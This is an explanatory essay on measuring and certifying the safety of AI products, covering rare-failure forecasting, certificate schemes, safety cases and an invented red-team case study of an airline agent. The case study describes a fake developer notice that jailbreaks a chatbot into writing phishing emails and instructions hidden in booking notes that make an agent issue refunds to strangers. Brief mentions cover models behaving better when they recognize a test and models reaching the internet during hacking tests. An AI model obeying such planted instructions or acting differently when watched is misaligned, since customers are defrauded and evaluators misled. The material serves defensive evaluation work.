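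A wide interval may also be a reason not to report a single number. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a medical review of how common certain causes of breathlessness are, calculated intervals in nearly the same way and gave no combined figure when the interval was wider than 10 percentage points. That standard would rule out summarizing the invented products with a single failure rate of 4.7%. A high generalizability coefficient wouldn't narrow this interval, because the coefficient concerns only the ranking of models.

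### Forecasting rare failures at scale

For failures too rare to appear in a test, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on their rate, because it uses nothing but the number of clean answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring how close the model came to failing.

They call this a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 0.1% will usually look safe when tried once, but it is much riskier than one with a probability of 0.0001%. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large n, it often follows the pattern

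−ln Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten riskiest prompts in the test, then use the equation to predict the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The left side of the equation falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and each further tenfold increase in n cuts it by a quarter again. The evaluator can therefore predict, without having seen a harmful answer, that the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%.

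Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Their forecasts for the riskiest of 90,000 prompts, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, this fell to 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the truth were 0.1% or 10%. A developer may still be able to use such a forecast to judge whether a problem is likely to appear after release.

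Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a key ingredient or term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

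Measuring small probabilities by sampling takes a large number of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alters a model's activations so that the model gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for how much more likely the alteration made each answer. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

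Their results also show that testing each request only once can miss many failures. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Rewording a request can also change how likely a model is to fail. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. One question about spreading xenophobia had about a one in 8 million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B, while one of its rewrites had a 28% chance. An evaluator who measured only the original wording, however precisely, would have underestimated the risk of that rewrite by a factor of about 2 million. Estimates from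 30% of the rewrites accurately predicted the risk of the worst rewrites in the other 70%. But the split was random, so nearly every request probably had rewrites in both parts. The test was therefore of predicting failures on new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting them on new requests.

Jones and colleagues state a similar assumption. Their method requires the test prompts and the prompts in real use to come from the same source and differ only in number. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but they did not test what happens when users find new purposes for a model or attackers adapt to its defences. A developer could meet the assumption more closely by taking test prompts from recent traffic and repeating the forecast as that traffic changes. For a product in a new language or with new tools, the developer would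 need prompts from that context before making any forecast.

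## What a certificate can cover

A buyer who wants to connect a chatbot to customers' accounts can't do much with a failure rate of somewhere between 0.7% and 26%. A certificate is something simpler, a signed statement that a product met a stated requirement, and it lets buyers rely on tests they didn't run. Its scope is the set of deployment contexts the statement applies to.

An issuer could limit a certificate to one exact configuration, extend it to everything built on a model, or certify a range of uses after testing some of them. Nobody has settled which is best for AI. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models and deployments.

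### One exact configuration

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which lists the product's exact version and settings, the threats it should resist, and assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory tests the product against that document, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

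An AI certificate of this kind would record the model version, the system prompt, the tools, the filters and their thresholds, the scaffold's code, and the settings for randomness and reasoning. Its advantage is that people can check it. A buyer can compare the record with the product, and a tester who finds a failure in that configuration knows exactly which statement is in doubt.

The main objection is that products change faster than certificates. In October 2002, more than two years after Windows 2000 went on sale, the American certifying body approved it with one particular service pack and one additional fix. Microsoft released the next service pack eight months later. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in the certified version. Customers who installed the patch were no longer running the configuration that the laboratory had tested.

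Under Common Criteria, the vendor of a certified product describes each change and its likely effects, and the certifying body either extends the certificate or requires a new evaluation. This works when engineers can trace what a change affects. With a language model they often can't, since a few lines in a system prompt can alter its answers on many subjects, as happened with Grok. A company that uses a model through an API may not know that the model has changed, as the wrong version of Gemini in Gringras's scaffold experiment shows.

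A certificate's assumptions limit what it covers as much as the version number does. Windows 2000 met a set of requirements written for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", so its certificate was weak evidence that it could resist determined attackers. A chatbot certificate with the same assumption would not cover jailbreaks.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is fairly close to this approach. As the Cloud Security Alliance describes the process, AIUC first helps the vendor fix gaps in its policies and safeguards. It then tests the agent in production for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

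Testing an agent in production also tests the wrapper around the model, which testing the model alone would not. However, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", and the vendor chooses both the agent to submit and the auditor. A vendor with five agents could submit the safest one, so a buyer has to check that the certificate covers the agent it is buying.

### A model in all its uses

An issuer could instead certify the model for every use, and base the verdict on the worst result anyone has obtained in any language or product. This makes most sense for dangers that depend on what the model knows. If skilled testers can't get useful help with a nerve agent even with the safeguards switched off, a change of system prompt or language is unlikely to supply the missing knowledge. The approach also accounts for attackers, who can look for the weakest product.

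But the worst known result depends on how much testing people have done. Suppose a model has a serious failure in 5% of contexts. Testing it in five randomly chosen contexts has a 23% chance of finding at least one failure, and testing it in 50 has a 92% chance. So the developer who tests more will usually get the worse verdict. A strict issuer would also refuse to certify products whose filters block the failure. Since nearly every model fails somewhere, it might certify nothing.

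The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also applies to models and not to AI systems. Companies can sign the code to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. Signatories still recognize that they should consider the software that others may foreseeably build the model into, because it can affect how well safeguards work. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law, so signing it doesn't amount to certification.

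The code's testing rules are meant to bring test conditions closer to real use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluators must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which its developer expects it to be used. They might add tools or a scaffold, or fine-tune the model. A chat test without tools or a scaffold would therefore be a poor way to assess a model that its developer expects to sell as a coding agent.

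Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes exceptions for a company that can't find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts and for one that has already shown the model to be comparably safe. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can demonstrate that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can rely on the Opus results for Sonnet.

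This rule lets a company legally rely on one model's test results for another, and whether that is sound depends on the danger being tested. A less capable model probably knows less about making weapons than a larger model in the same family, but it isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack was on the less capable fallback model. A company that wants to rely on a related model's results should at least rerun the attacks that came closest to succeeding.

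The shortcut can also limit what outsiders learn. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says signatories should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed, but models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. The public might therefore have no summary of why the company thinks the results carry over.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards also applies to models, but its claim is much more modest. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that common jailbreaks can't reliably get practical help in the leaderboard's five weapons and cyberattack domains. Timm and colleagues explain that a model can pass and still be insecure, but that a failing model lacks protections other developers already use.

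Several parts of the test limit what a pass covers. Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks and no agent scaffold. Their 75% threshold meant a model could pass even if a jailbreak worked on 70% of the requests in a domain. They also ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only at high reasoning settings, which generally make models harder to jailbreak. A failure at a high setting is therefore strong evidence against a model, but customers who use a lower setting can't infer from a pass how well it would resist.

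### A range of uses from a sample

The third approach is to list the contexts in which people will use a product, test a sample of them, and certify the whole range on condition that the company monitors the product and retests it. This gives buyers the kind of statement they usually want. For example, if 59 randomly chosen contexts all pass, the issuer can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the listed contexts would pass, provided each test reliably detects a failure.

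Nobody has a complete list of contexts for a general chatbot, and attackers will look for ones that aren't listed. Even with a good list, failures can be concentrated in one group of users, because the remaining 5% of contexts might include every Swahili-speaking customer. The issuer should therefore sample contexts separately for each language and type of user, and test every context in groups that have only a few.

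A narrower product has fewer contexts to test. An agent that can only track parcels, for example, has far fewer than a general assistant with a web browser. CSET suggests that developers could closely restrict what a model can do, instead of listing what it can't do, and that red teams could help define the boundary.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) advises companies to measure performance under conditions similar to deployment and to document how far the results can be generalized. A companion document for generative AI (2024) warns against extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal assessments. Both are voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify the results. A company could follow this advice by disclosing that it tested only in English, but its Yoruba-speaking customers would still have no evidence of how well the system works in their language.

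Retests can be scheduled at fixed intervals or triggered by changes to the product. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with an established audit of a company's controls and includes quarterly tests. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day of the quarter, it will be live for an average of about six weeks before the next test. A short failure may start and end between tests, as Grok's 16-hour failure probably would have.

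The EU code (Samwald et al.) also ties testing to events. It requires lighter tests at points each company defines, such as when the company gives more users access, lets the model use more computing power to answer, or changes what the model can do in its surroundings. Companies must also monitor models after release and take account of serious incidents. If the results give cause for concern, they must broaden the assessment or repeat it in full.

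Companies must separately reassess their overall safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model counts as a reason if it probably indicates an unacceptable risk in one of the company's own models. Under the code, another company's failure can therefore be evidence of a risk, but it isn't assumed to carry over.

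### The auditors promised in the White House accord

Another scheme examines the company's controls. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors that oversees the rest. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

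Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

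An auditor could find that a company's monitoring works as designed while one of its products still has a jailbreak. Even if the audit is right about the controls, buyers would be wrong to treat it as a test of the product. Desai warns that customers might mistake a favourable but narrow report for a broader endorsement, and that the accord doesn't define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions, so two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

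Desai also says a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the firm helped design the controls it is assessing. AIUC's process raises a similar concern because AIUC helps vendors fix gaps before it runs the technical tests, although another firm carries out the audit.

The table compares what a favourable result covers in each scheme and what should lead to a new assessment.

| Scheme | What a favourable result covers | What leads to a new assessment |
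|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One version in listed settings, against listed threats | A major change, or expiry of the certificate |
| AIUC-1 | The agent that the vendor submitted | The next scheduled test |
| EU code | The company's own judgment that a model's systemic risks are acceptable | Trigger points, serious incidents and material changes in risk |
| Minimal Standard | One model version, against common fixed attacks in five domains | A new model version or a new edition of the standard |
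| NIST guidance | No certificate | The organization decides |
| White House accord | The company's internal controls | The accord sets no rule |

Only the Common Criteria certificate applies to an exact configuration from the start. With the others, a buyer should ask for the test date and a list of everything that has changed since.

### What one failure disproves

If a tester finds a jailbreak in exactly the configuration that a certificate covers, and others reproduce it, whether the certificate is false depends on what the issuer claimed.

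| Claim in the certificate | Effect of the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak works on this product | The claim is false |
| The product withstood these 500 attacks | The claim is still true if the jailbreak wasn't one of them |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 customer requests get a harmful answer | The claim may be true, depending on how often people use the jailbreak |
| All products built on this model are safe | The claim is false, but the other products may still be safe |

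An issuer should almost never make the claim in the first row, because a single failure would disprove it and no amount of testing can rule one out. A claim about a rate is easier to defend, because one failure in a few hundred prompts isn't enough to reject a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000. It also isn't enough to estimate the rate, especially if a red team chose the prompts because they seemed likely to cause a failure.

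Reproducing a failure may take many attempts. If a jailbreak works once in 50 tries on average, a developer who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work, and needs about 150 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The issuer should specify the number of tries in advance, or a company could dismiss a real failure after a few unsuccessful attempts.

A certificate can also remain true after it has stopped being useful. If a new attack defeats a product that withstood 500 older ones, the record of the test is still accurate, but buyers need to know about the new attack. Issuers therefore need rules for suspending a certificate while they investigate and for withdrawing it when a claim turns out to be false.

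### Stating the assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have long used safety cases, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed in 2024 to adapt them to advanced AI. A British defence standard requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The writer therefore has to specify the deployment context and explain why the evidence applies to it.

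Suppose an airline claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 Spanish conversations with its customer-service agent contain a harmful answer. Its evidence is 4,000 independent test conversations with no harmful answers. The numbers support the claim only under several assumptions about the link between the test and real use:

| Assumption | How to check it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use the configuration that the airline tested | Compare the versions, prompts and filters every day | Any unrecorded difference |
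| Customers' conversations resemble the test conversations | Test the agent on a random sample of recent conversations | A clearly higher failure rate |
| The model doesn't behave better because it recognizes the test | Compare the test with replayed customer sessions | More failures in the replays |
| The judge detects harmful answers in Spanish | Have native speakers review a sample | Harmful answers that the judge missed |

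Writing the assumptions down also helps the airline decide where to spend money. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that all the assumptions hold, and a 95% chance that the claim is true if they do. The reviewer should then be at least 76% confident in the claim (0.8 × 0.95). Running more tests might raise the 95% to 99%, which would raise that minimum only to 79%. Checking the assumptions might raise the 80% to 95%, which would raise the minimum to 90%.

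An explicit assumption is also easier to test. A safety case for the tests behind Anthropic's four hacking incidents would have stated the false assumption that the models couldn't reach the internet. An engineer could have checked it by trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment.

The main objection to safety cases is that their writers usually want the system to pass. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed serious dangers. An AI company could make the same mistake by listing only the assumptions it expects to hold. An independent reviewer should therefore look for missing assumptions and have enough access to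 the product to test them.

Access to an AI product includes its system prompts. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes asking whether a company has supplied the prompts for all of its own systems that use a model. It also suggests comparing the supplied prompts with those outsiders have extracted, to check that the supplied versions are in use.

### A jailbreak in one of two products

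Suppose a company sells an English-language writing chatbot and a customer-service agent for airlines, both built on the same model. The agent works in English, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili, and can look up bookings and issue refunds. Unlike the chatbot, it has a filter that checks incoming messages. The agent's certificate covers resistance to jailbreaks in all four languages.

A red team finds that a fake notice from the model's developer gets the chatbot to write phishing emails, which trick people into revealing their passwords. The issuer must decide what this means for the agent. All the results below are invented.

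To reproduce the failure in the chatbot, the testers repeat the original prompt 50 times, and it triggers the failure 30 times. They then write 20 new prompts using the same method and try each one ten times. Fourteen work at least once, so the problem isn't limited to one wording. The issuer should withdraw any claim that the chatbot resists this method. It should also put the agent's certificate under review, because the agent and the chatbot share a model.

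The testers next attack the agent in English, because a successful attack would justify immediate action to protect customers. They use a copy of the agent with all its safeguards and a simulated refund tool, and confirm that the copy can't reach real accounts. None of the 20 prompts works in ten tries, but with so few prompts, up to about 14% of similar prompts could still work.

**The testers look for what protected the agent.** They send the prompts to the bare model, and 15 work. They switch off the filter in their copy of the agent, and 13 work. The filter therefore seems to provide most of the protection, and the English result will hold only while the filter stays in place. The model's developer should also warn its other customers, whose products may have no such filter. If the bare model had resisted the prompts, the testers would have looked for a cause in the chatbot's wrapper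 and checked whether the agent shared it.

To test the other languages, native speakers adapt the prompts instead of translating them word for word. They also try plain harmful requests and harmless ones, to check that the agent understands each language. None of the 20 jailbreak prompts works in Spanish, one works in Hindi and six work in Swahili. The company should switch off the agent in Hindi and Swahili, or send those customers to human staff, until it has a fix.

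The company fixes the filter by having it translate each message into English before checking it. Because this changes the configuration in every language, the earlier English and Spanish results no longer apply. The testers write 20 new prompts for each language, since the company may have adjusted the filter to block the old ones. They try each new prompt ten times, and none works.

**Harms that only the agent can cause need their own tests.** The chatbot can't issue refunds, so its jailbreak gave no direct evidence about them. The testers hide instructions in 40 booking notes, and two of the notes get the agent to send a refund to a stranger. The company changes the payment software so that it refunds only the card that paid for the booking. The testers check this rule by sending the payment software requests for forbidden refunds, without involving the model.

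Reviewers can measure the failure rate in real use. If native speakers review 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from a given period in each language and find no harmful answers, the rate for each language in that period was probably below 0.1%, provided the reviewers would have recognized any harmful answer.

| After this step | What the issuer may state about the agent |
|---|---|
| Reproducing the failure | The certificate is under review because a related product has failed |
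| English test | The agent withstood 20 prompts of this type in English; the other languages remain under review |
| Test without the filter | The English result applies only with this version of the filter |
| Other languages | The agent failed in Hindi and Swahili; the English and Spanish results cover only the tested prompts |
| Test of the new filter | The agent withstood 20 new prompts of this type in each of four languages |
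| Refund test | The payment software refunds only the original card |
| Review of real conversations | The estimated rate of harmful answers was below 0.1% in each language during the period reviewed |

The statement about refunds has the widest scope. It holds in every language and against every jailbreak because ordinary software enforces the refund limit whatever the model does. Companies should enforce limits this way when they can, although no simple rule could block every phishing email the agent might write.

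To support a claim that fewer than 1% of prompts of this type succeed in a given language, the testers would need to try about 300 independent prompts in that language without any succeeding. That result would not cover other types of jailbreak. A broader claim would require a new red team to attack the agent using the team's own methods.

The final certificate should list the changes that invalidate each statement. A new language needs its own tests before the certificate can cover it. A new model version, system prompt or filter invalidates the statements about jailbreaks and harmful answers, but the statement about refunds remains valid until someone changes the payment software or gives the agent another way to send money.
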